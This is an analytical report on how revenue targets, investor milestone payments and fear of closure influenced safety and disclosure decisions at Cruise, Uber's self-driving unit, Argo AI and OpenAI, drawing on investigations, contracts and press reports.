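Cruise's managers knew about the dragging before they briefed any regulator. At 3.45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees had heard about it before that day's briefings began.

Cruise's managers focused first on the press, spending much of the night trying to correct early headlines that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. At 6.45 a.m. they discussed adding the dragging to the company's public statement and decided against it. That afternoon Cruise's press staff were still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, though they knew by then that this was false. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

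Cruise then held four briefings for officials. Each time, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and wait for questions. Wood played it from his home computer over a bad internet connection. The picture froze or went blank in the meetings with the mayor's office, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the driverless permit. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in any of these three meetings. The DMV's officials don't believe they were shown the full video, and a search of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

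The video worked properly in the last meeting, with the city's transport, police and fire departments. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes.

Poor internet doesn't explain why nobody at Cruise told regulators about the car's second movement. Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called it the "Biggest issue candidly". After the DMV meeting, one Cruise official messaged another with the concern that no regulator had noticed it. Another employee reportedly said that Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask".

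NHTSA requires a company's written reports to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, filed about two hours after its engineers had presented their chart, omitted the dragging. A paralegal had sole authority over the second report, due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates, heard only about the woman's medical condition, and reported nothing new.

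#### The link to expansion

Throughout these weeks, Cruise was asking the DMV for permission to expand. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet. He offered to postpone because of the crash, but Cruise's head of government affairs kept the appointment. On 16 October a DMV official hinted that the agency wanted to finish dealing with the crash before moving on to Cruise's "ramp up plan". A week later Cruise asked a political consultant why the DMV had gone quiet about the expansion request.

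The same team therefore had to tell the DMV about a serious crash and persuade it to allow more cars. That gave the team an obvious motive to play down the crash, and it is the closest documented connection between Cruise's growth plans and what it told regulators. But no published message shows anybody withholding information about the dragging for that reason. The messages do show anger about the headlines. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, which would be strange if it planned to hide the dragging, although the DMV waited ten days for its copy.

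### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits over the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Barra had promoted Cruise's expansion on a call with financial analysts that same day. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country within days and recalled all 950 systems in early November. NHTSA later closed its investigation into how the cars behaved around pedestrians, citing the recall.

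California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days. Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle, then raised the offer to $112,500, which the commission accepted in 2024. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

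These penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly what Cruise was spending every ten hours. A manager weighing the risk of being caught against the cost of a delay would have had little to fear from fines of this size. Losing the permit was more serious because it ended Cruise's business in the city where it had launched.

### What the Quinn Emanuel report covers

Most of what the public knows about these events comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a failure to understand Cruise's obligations to them and the public. It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. Cruise accepted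 these conclusions. Nine people had left the company in December 2023, in addition to the chief product officer, the head of communications and Vogt.

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told officials and the press. The firm explicitly excluded the safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes from its review, so its report can't be used to judge whether Cruise expanded too quickly. The absence of commercial pressure from its list of causes is therefore weak evidence that such pressure played no part. The lawyers didn't interview any regulators, so their account of the disputed meetings relies mostly on Cruise's employees and records. They made their finding on intent ten months before Cruise admitted to the false report.

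Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's, and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. GM was one of the law firm's clients. The lawyers' finding that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM" appears in a footnote, with no evidence that a reader could check.

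### Did the targets change Cruise's decisions?

The four-link test checks whether a target existed, whether the people deciding felt pressure from it, whether the decision changed, and whether the decision would have been different without the target. The first two links are well supported for Cruise. GM published the $50 billion figure, and Vogt, who made the main decisions, announced the $1 billion target himself. Whether the other two links hold depends on the decision being examined.

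| Decision | Connection to growth | Evidence that the decision changed | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening to the public, February 2022 | Barra tied it to the $50 billion goal | None public; former staff disagree about readiness | Competition with Waymo; SoftBank's payment |
| Expansion in 2023 | GM's finance chief wanted "the numbers"; one person reported a $150 million goal | One person said that Vogt decided on deployments "on the fly at night" | Vogt's own wish to grow |
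| Keeping the fleet on the road, 3 October 2023 | A shutdown would have cut revenue and delayed expansion | Smaller problems had stopped the fleet in 2022, according to one former employee | The cars' record of few injuries |
| Leaving out the dragging, October 2023 | Cruise wanted the DMV to approve a larger fleet | Staff knew about the dragging and didn't raise it | Anger at the press; disorganisation |

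The evidence that revenue targets influenced Cruise's decisions is strongest for the 2023 expansion. Cruise could not have met its targets without many more cars, GM's finance chief was telling investors that revenue had to start coming in, and people inside the company noticed the change of pace. The expansion also made a crash like this one likely to happen sooner, even if each mile was as safe as before, because a larger fleet encounters rare situations more often. But nobody has produced a record of Cruise skipping a test or lowering a launch standard. It's also unknown whether Cruise would have found the fault that caused the dragging if it had expanded more slowly.

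#### Vogt's ambition or GM's pressure

Vogt might well have expanded just as fast without GM's targets. He built his first self-driving prototype at 13, and he mentioned this when he pleaded with the DMV's director not to suspend Cruise's permit. Having a large, rich parent company can't fully explain Cruise's fast expansion, because Waymo had one too and grew more slowly. In *On GM & Cruise*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, contrasted Waymo with Cruise and its "really aggressive scaling strategy".

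Yet Vogt's ambition doesn't excuse GM. He became chief executive while GM controlled the board, and GM then publicly adopted the $1 billion target. If he would always choose growth, a parent worried about safety had reason to restrain him, but GM's finance chief was encouraging him instead.

GM held four of the seven board seats, and it was also more involved in Cruise than the footnote suggests. According to Mathews, Cruise sent regular mileage reports to the board and other GM managers and told GM about all major incidents, and GM's head of product safety had scheduled meetings with Cruise's leaders. Although GM left the daily work to Cruise, the revenue a parent promises investors can still determine how fast its subsidiary expands. The multitask model would then predict plenty of effort on expansion and less on anything GM couldn't easily see.

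#### GM's part in the disclosure

The best evidence that GM made Cruise more careful is the third report to NHTSA, filed in early November. Cruise's chief legal officer reviewed it at GM's urging and told staff to include the dragging. One of Cruise's lawyers objected that this was unnecessary because the recall notice would mention it anyway. GM pressed again, and Cruise included it. Smith noted that this episode is one of the few places where GM appears in the report.

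GM deserves some credit for this, but not much. By then the DMV had suspended the permits, and NHTSA had held the full video for a month and had itself raised the car's second movement in mid-October. The disclosure corrected the written record, but NHTSA learned nothing important from it.

The episode mainly shows that GM could overrule a Cruise lawyer on a safety disclosure within days, using powers it already had. Whether it could have done the same for the first two reports depends on when it learned about the dragging. If Cruise followed its usual practice of reporting major incidents to GM, GM may have learned weeks earlier, but neither company has made the date public.

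## Payments that depend on a launch or a profit threshold

A milestone payment, which an investor makes only once a stated event has happened, ties a large reward to a single date, whereas a revenue target gives a small reward for each extra sale. The payment hardly affects anyone's decisions while the event is years away, but in the last few weeks before it, a short delay for testing can look very expensive.

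### How a payment changes the decision to wait

SoftBank promised to pay Cruise $1.35 billion. The numbers in the following example are invented. A robotaxi company can launch now or test for two more months. Testing would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3% to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $40 million. The delay would cost $20 million, so the company waits.

Suppose an investor has promised the company $1.35 billion at launch. The managers see a 5% risk that the company would lose the payment if it delayed the launch, perhaps because the investor ran short of cash.

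| | No payment | $1.35 billion due at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of waiting (lower accident risk) | $40 million | $40 million |
| Direct cost of waiting | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss of the payment (5% of $1.35 billion) | None | $67.5 million |
| Net result of waiting | Gain of $20 million | Loss of $47.5 million |

The company launches, as it would whenever the chance of losing the payment exceeded about 1.5%. At a 5% chance, it would wait only if the accident would cost it more than about $4.4 billion.

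The example assumes that a late launch can lose the company the whole payment. If the money instead arrived two months late, the company would lose only the interest, about $18 million at 8% a year. Waiting would then cost $38 million and bring a benefit of $40 million, so the company would have a slight reason to wait. The example also assumes that nobody else would provide the money, but the company could try to sell the shares this investor would have received to somebody else. With a 5% risk, the company has reason to launch early only if losing this investor would leave it more than $400 million worse off.

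### SoftBank and Cruise

In May 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. It would pay $900 million at the start and $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment", according to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018). In its announcement, *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (2018), GM said it expected the money to take Cruise to "commercialization at scale beginning in 2019".

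GM Cruise Holdings' *Form of Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2018) sets out the detailed terms. Cruise could notify SoftBank when it believed in good faith that it would be ready to deploy driverless cars commercially within 120 days. Once it was ready, Cruise had three business days to confirm this, and SoftBank then had 50 days to pay. The only other conditions were clearance from the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks and the absence of any law or court order blocking the payment. The payment clause had no safety test and no outside judge of whether the cars were ready. A company acting in good faith could hardly call a dangerous car ready, so the clause required some degree of safety, but Cruise decided how safe the cars had to be.

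If SoftBank backed out, it would lose its veto over certain decisions, such as issuing shares that ranked above its own. If it still hadn't paid after another 15 days, the 7% annual return on its shares would fall to 3.5%, and its first shares would convert into 37.5% fewer ordinary shares. The clause set no date by which Cruise had to deploy, so a delay would normally postpone the payment rather than cancel it. The penalties and the lack of a deadline both make Cruise's case more like the version of the example in which the company waits.

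Cruise put off its 2019 launch because of safety and regulatory concerns, according to *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles* (Demaitre, 2022). The delay lasted more than two years despite the promise of $1.35 billion, which is the best evidence that the payment had limited influence on Cruise.

#### A loosely worded condition

On 1 February 2022 Cruise invited the public to sign up for driverless rides in San Francisco and announced that it had earned SoftBank's second payment. Vogt wrote that SoftBank had agreed to invest "when we started operating fully driverless cars" and that "we've officially hit that milestone". The rides were free, and *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis* (Lee and Jin, 2022) reported that Cruise was still hoping for a permit to charge for driverless rides. Four weeks later California's utilities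 regulator (CPUC, 2022) moved Cruise from a pilot programme to a deployment programme, but only for cars with a driver on board.

Accounts of the condition differed. Taipei Times (2022) reported that GM told analysts the free rides had triggered SoftBank's obligation. Weil, SoftBank's law firm, describes the money as due when Cruise achieved commercial deployment. In March, Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank's $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise* described the condition as deploying cars in a ride-sharing business, "something it has yet to do". Cruise seems to have had the better argument, because the contract defined commercial deployment as the date of readiness and the payment clause didn't mention fares. Still, the loose condition let Cruise claim $1.35 billion by opening a small free service on a date it chose.

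#### SoftBank doesn't pay

SoftBank never made the payment. On 17 March GM agreed to buy SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and to invest the $1.35 billion in its place (General Motors, 2022). If Cruise sent its notice on 1 February, SoftBank had until 23 March to pay, so it may not have broken the contract. Nobody gave an official reason. *GM Ups Stake in Cruise* (Hope, 2022) noted that SoftBank was struggling with debt and that its chief executive had said in February that it would sell "a good chunk of assets". An investor's own money troubles can put a milestone payment at risk, even one with penalties attached.

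But Cruise lost nothing, because GM replaced the money within seven weeks. Cruise might also have found another buyer for the shares. SoftBank was due to pay about 52% more per share than in 2018, while GM paid about 75% more for SoftBank's stake than the roughly $1.2 billion SoftBank had put in. SoftBank's promised price was therefore probably no better than the market price by 2022. If Cruise's managers understood this, they had much less reason to hurry than one would expect with $1.35 billion at stake. GM had more reason to, since it was the company most likely to have to pay if SoftBank didn't.

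No known document ties the launch date to SoftBank's promised payment. Vogt knew about the payment, but there is no public evidence that he moved the launch forward or that Cruise would have launched later without it. Competition with Waymo and GM's $50 billion goal were also reasons to launch.

The buyout changed who could put pressure on Cruise in two ways. SoftBank gave up its rights to nominate a director and veto some decisions when it sold its shares. Hetzner (2022), in *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO*, saw the deal as a way for GM to bind Cruise more closely to itself. GM and Cruise also stopped making employees' share awards, worth about $4 billion in total, depend on an event such as a stock market listing. Employees now had only to stay long enough to receive them, and GM agreed to buy shares from them from time to time. This gave employees less reason to want an early listing,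 though they still gained if Cruise became more valuable.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reversed the usual arrangement, because Microsoft, the investor, would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI reached the milestone. The milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through public statements about it.

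Originally, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which gave it a way to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights. Nolan reported that Microsoft feared a premature declaration based on one high-performing model. This clause could have helped safety by keeping the most powerful systems out of a commercial licence. But it also gave OpenAI an incentive to exaggerate what a model could do, and gave Microsoft a financial reason to dispute any claim of AGI, even a true one.

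In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This mostly protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay it in full. OpenAI could no longer end those rights by announcing a breakthrough, because the test depended on how much its systems could earn, regardless of how safe or capable they were.

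The threshold was probably too distant to affect any particular release. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. The reported wording also left room for the two companies to argue for years over a forecast, because it referred to the ability to generate profits, not to profits already earned.

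In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It would also have access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that counted as AGI. Microsoft therefore had much less to fear from an early declaration, and OpenAI could gain only from one that the panel confirmed. The panel would still judge only capability, and a model could qualify as AGI and be unsafe to release. Extending Microsoft's access past AGI also removed most of the AGI clause's value as a safety measure.

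OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this wording that the AGI clause was dead.

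Declaring AGI would no longer end these payments, so they give OpenAI no reason to declare it and Microsoft no reason to resist a declaration. But the cap creates a new threshold. Once OpenAI has paid the full amount, it can keep all of its later revenue, so selling more now brings that date closer. This incentive works like an ordinary revenue target and is much weaker than the old clause's might have been.

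### Conditions on new money for OpenAI

SoftBank and other investors had made part of their funding for OpenAI conditional on a restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October 2025. Nolan reported that this gave OpenAI access to the full amount. The condition didn't require a launch, but it affected OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft, which had to agree to the restructuring. Those talks, which also produced the AGI panel, took nearly a year. OpenAI couldn't collect all of the promised money while they continued, which probably strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position.

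The condition also gave public officials some influence, because OpenAI wanted to avoid a court challenge from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". An investor's condition can therefore help safety unintentionally if a company has to satisfy a regulator before it can collect the money.

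#### Amazon's $35 billion

In OpenAI's next large funding round, in February 2026, SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion each, and Amazon up to $50 billion, according to IFR (2026). Amazon was to pay $15 billion by the end of March. It could pay the other $35 billion at any time, but had to pay it if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, according to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026). If neither happened and Amazon chose not to pay, the commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

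OpenAI could have lost this payment by delaying past the end date. Calculated as in the worked example, even a 1% risk of losing $35 billion is equivalent to a $350 million cost if nobody else would provide the money. But OpenAI had almost three years to meet the conditions, so a few weeks of extra testing in 2026 would hardly have raised that risk.

Amazon blacked out the milestones in the published contract. The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported the likely conditions before the companies announced the deal, and Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that the milestone was AGI. GeekWire was sceptical because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, as part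 of Microsoft's did, so his remark doesn't rule out a payment that falls due at AGI.

If the reports are right, OpenAI had two financial reasons to declare AGI between February and April 2026. Microsoft would have lost some of its rights if the panel accepted the declaration, and Amazon would have had to pay if OpenAI reached AGI.

Amazon paid although OpenAI had not gone public. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion by 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had only filed confidentially for a listing, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. Amazon didn't explain why it had paid.

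The first instalment was probably voluntary. Under Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares at once if OpenAI met a milestone or listed. It could buy only some of them if it chose to buy early, or if the law temporarily prevented it from buying the rest. The final $21.3 billion could have been voluntary or due under the secret milestone, so it is impossible to say whether OpenAI met that milestone.

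Amazon's freedom to pay early gave it influence over OpenAI, which had a reason to keep Amazon satisfied in general even if no particular release would trigger the payment. GeekWire also found that the $35 billion commitment would end if the companies' agreement to develop products together ended, so a serious dispute over products could have cost OpenAI the investment.

### A condition that includes a safety test

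Amazon's contract with OpenAI shows that investors are willing to attach detailed conditions to a payment. OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief had to certify that the company had kept its promises to Amazon and that certain statements about itself were true. Regulators had to give any legally required approvals, and OpenAI could not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself. None of the readable closing conditions refers to model safety testing, but Amazon blacked out several others.

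A robotaxi investor could agree to pay once an outside assessor has confirmed that the cars pass a fixed set of tests, including tests of rare situations such as a person trapped under a car. For a language model, the condition might be that outside testers have had the final version for six weeks and that the developer has fixed every serious fault they found. The company and the investor would choose the assessor together and pay the same fee whatever the result. A senior officer could certify that the company had given the assessor everything the assessor asked for.

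The test would do little good if the company could still lose the payment by taking time to pass it. Amazon's contract partly solved this problem for regulatory approvals. If they were late, the payment was due five business days after they arrived. An investor could treat safety tests the same way and extend any final deadline by the length of a delay the assessor requests. In the worked example, this removes the $67.5 million cost, so the company waits again.

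Holding money back until after the launch is a weaker remedy. The investor in the example could withhold 10% of the $1.35 billion for a year and pay it only if there is no serious accident. Waiting cuts the risk of an accident by two percentage points, so withholding the money would make waiting worth only $2.7 million more. Even if the investor withheld the full sum, waiting would be worth $67 million, less than the $87.5 million it would cost. The company would also have a new reason to hide an accident. Cruise's managers failed to tell regulators about the dragging even though no payment of this kind was at stake.

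If more than a billion dollars depended on a safety test, engineers would also have a strong reason to prepare for the listed situations and neglect the others, as the multitask model predicts. The investor could instead pay once the assessor has finished and published the results, whatever they are. This puts less pressure on the assessor, but the company could fail the tests, collect the money and launch anyway, unless a regulator or its own board stopped it.

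Companies might resist such conditions because an investor could use them to avoid paying. SoftBank was short of money in early 2022 and might have welcomed a disagreement over whether Cruise's cars had passed a safety test. The more judgment a test requires, the easier it is to dispute the result, whereas nobody can seriously dispute whether a company has listed its shares.

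## The threat of closure and the effect of patient funding

A robotaxi unit can spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year for a decade before it earns much, so it depends on a parent that is willing to wait. Managers who suspect that the parent is losing patience have to persuade it quickly to keep funding the unit. A smooth demonstration ride or a public launch will help them more than a year of careful testing that the parent's executives hardly notice.

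### Why a threatened unit hurries

Suppose a parent company will decide in six months whether to keep funding its robotaxi unit. The unit's managers can spend those months testing or rush to prepare an impressive demonstration. Suppose also that rushing raises the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 5%, and that a serious accident always closes the unit.

| | Keep testing | Rush |
| --- | --- | --- |
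| Chance of a serious accident | 1% | 5% |
| Threatened unit: chance that the parent keeps paying if there is no accident | 40% | 70% |
| Threatened unit: chance of survival | 39.6% | 66.5% |
| Securely funded unit: chance of survival | 99% | 95% |

Managers who want to keep the unit open will rush if it is under threat and keep testing if its funding is secure. Under threat, rushing would be worthwhile for them even if the demonstration raised the chance of further funding from the parent only slightly, from 40% to 42%.

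Most managers would also hate to cause a death, whatever happened to the unit. But rushing raises the unit's chance of survival by 27 percentage points and the chance of an accident by only four. A manager would have to mind an accident nearly seven times as much as losing the unit for testing to be the better choice.

Threatened managers take this risk partly because they have less to lose. If an accident happens, they lose only a 40% chance that their unit will survive, whereas the managers of a secure unit lose its almost certain survival. Economists call the extreme case "gambling for resurrection", as when a failing bank makes risky loans because only a big win can save it.

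The example assumes that the parent can't tell a good demonstration from real progress. If the parent asked for test results and ignored the smooth ride, managers would gain nothing by rushing. Secure funding also has a drawback, because a parent that promises to keep paying whatever happens gives up its simplest way of stopping a badly run unit. Secure funding doesn't remove other reasons to hurry, such as a rival's progress or shares that gain value as the unit grows.

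### What investigators found in Tempe

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), a division with more than 1,000 employees, to build self-driving cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018 one of its test cars, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

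The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

1. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
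2. Over the next four seconds the classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. It then held back from braking for one second, as ATG had designed it to do.
4. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.
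5. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

#### The braking settings

ATG's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or a very abrupt change in speed. The car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. In an emergency, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. After that, the car braked if braking within ATG's limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it slowed only gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. ATG told the investigators that it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

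The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever ATG's software was driving. Volvo and ATG considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

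A cautious developer could defend each of these settings in an experimental car, since false alarms cause crashes too. Together, the settings left the operator as almost the only protection against a crash.

#### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, each ATG test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. ATG then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and left no second observer in the car.

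ATG had reason to know that operators' attention was a problem. Supervisors rarely watched the video from inside the cars, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. ATG dismissed nine and retrained nine. An attentive operator in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to react, according to the NTSB, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

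#### The missing safety plan

ATG had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Its head of operations also handled safety, but had no experience in safety management. ATG trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but its software could not anticipate them. Its cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times. Someone responsible for risk across the whole unit might have noticed the mismatch between the training and the software.

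The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, but not deadlines or fear of closure. In the NTSB's account of the decisions, ATG's wish to run more test cars comes closest to a commercial motive.

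### What insiders alleged

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and considered closing the self-driving unit, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018) and ABC15. Uber was losing a great deal of money, and Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, wrote that many observers thought its future depended on cars that needed no paid driver. A parent company in that position can't easily promise its subsidiary patient funding.

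ATG planned to start a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018. Khosrowshahi was due to visit in April, and the Arizona team wanted to give him a ride in which no human had to take over. That would have been difficult, because in March ATG was struggling to reach its target of 20 kilometres (about 13 miles) between interventions, according to Autofile. The 13-mile figure seems to have been the target, although Boing Boing reported it as the distance the cars managed.

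Business Insider spoke to seven current and former ATG employees later in 2018 and saw internal emails and meeting notes. Employees said that ATG's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would cancel the project and badly wanted to impress him with a pleasant ride. Senior engineers earned more than $400,000 a year and directors about $1 million, so closure would have cost them a lot. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. One former engineer blamed the bonuses for everything that went wrong. Uber replied that only a few people had received bonuses of this kind and that it had since ended them.

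In November 2017 an ATG product manager circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. Employees linked the email to the document because a car that brakes less often gives a smoother ride.

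But the engineers gave safety as their reason. They said sudden braking could cause a collision if the driver behind wasn't paying attention, and they expected ATG's operator to deal with any real emergency. That agrees with what ATG later told the NTSB. The two-day gap suggests that the chief executive's ride may have played a part, but nobody has produced a message in which an engineer gives it as the reason for limiting the brakes.

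| Decision | What the NTSB established | Reason ATG gave | What insiders alleged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limiting emergency braking | The car waited one second and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres | Managers wanted a smooth ride for Khosrowshahi |
| Switching off Volvo's braking | ATG removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it | The two systems interfered with each other | No separate motive |
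| Using one operator | The operator had more to do and no backup | The tablet made the work simpler, and ATG could run more cars | ATG wanted more miles without hiring more people, and some staff thought it unsafe |

*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that a manager in the unit had emailed Uber executives about safety only days before the crash. Business Insider described an email sent at about the same time, in which a lead safety driver complained to ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer, about working conditions, especially the use of one operator per car. Meyhofer had little time to act on this email, although employees had objected to the move to one operator when ATG made it.

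#### Did fear of closure change ATG's decisions?

ATG's case, unlike Cruise's, includes a documented change in a safety practice. ATG dropped its rule of two operators per car in September and October 2017, a few months before the crash and just after the arrival of a chief executive who was considering closure.

It is less clear that the threat caused the change. ATG was behind its competitors and wanted more test miles, and putting one operator in each car would have provided them under any chief executive. Some employees told Business Insider that the mistakes were less deliberate than the story about the ride suggests. They said teams didn't know what other teams had switched off, and nobody saw the combined effect. The NTSB's finding that ATG had no safety plan supports their account.

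The threat of closure may also have faded before the crash. ABC15 reports that Khosrowshahi changed his mind after visiting Pittsburgh in the spring, but gives no date. A passage that Boing Boing quoted five days after the crash already describes him as convinced that the unit mattered to Uber's future. His doubts were probably greatest in the autumn, when ATG made the decisions on braking and operators. Staff may have kept worrying long after he made up his mind.

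Even if the engineers limited the brakes purely for safety, the threat of closure could have affected the options they considered. They were choosing between two ways of running immature software on public roads. Taking the cars off the road until the software raised fewer false alarms would have avoided the problem, but it would have left ATG with no ride to offer Khosrowshahi and no service by December. Employees told Business Insider that ATG's simulation work was almost nonexistent before the crash. The unit had hired a specialist to improve it only that February.

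### Uber's reforms and the sale of the unit

ATG stopped all road tests the day after the crash and didn't resume them until 20 December 2018. During those nine months, it fairly quickly solved the incompatibility that had justified switching off Volvo's emergency braking. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on a way to decide between conflicting brake commands, so Volvo's system could stay on. ATG also removed the one-second wait and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the force of a crash.

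ATG put two operators back in each car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. It set up a safety department under an experienced safety manager and made the teams responsible for training and operational safety independent of those developing the cars. Any employee could ask for testing to stop. When ATG simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The NTSB said the new operator checks and ATG's safety management plans began to address the problems it had found.

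After the fatal crash, Uber accepted that ATG would stay off the road for nine months and then restart on only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Managers who feared for the unit's survival could hardly have proposed this before the crash.

Khosrowshahi told employees several times at a meeting that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. In a later staff survey, employees felt good about the cars' safety, though some insiders told Business Insider that the underlying culture hadn't changed. The pressure for visible progress also continued. At a September 2018 meeting, while the cars were still off the road, Meyhofer's senior managers heard that ATG had to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

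Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020. Automotive World described the sale as part of Uber's search for profitability, although Khosrowshahi had said a month after the crash that Uber was "absolutely committed" to self-driving cars. ATG had expected to finish its new safety management system by 2024, years after the sale. The fears people had for the unit's future in 2017 came true about three years later.

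### The closures of Argo AI and Cruise

Ford and Volkswagen each owned about 39% of Argo AI, which developed self-driving technology for them. They stopped funding it in October 2022, and it shut down. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off" (Fortune, 2022). Ford preferred to spend the money on driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner. On its earnings call, Ford added that companies had put more than $100 billion into fully autonomous driving without anyone finding a profitable business model at scale (transcribed by Equibles, 2022).

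None of these reasons concerned safety. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and lost $827 million for the quarter, according to Autocar's *Ford loses $827m after closure of self-driving start-up*. Ford had committed its first $1 billion to Argo five years earlier.

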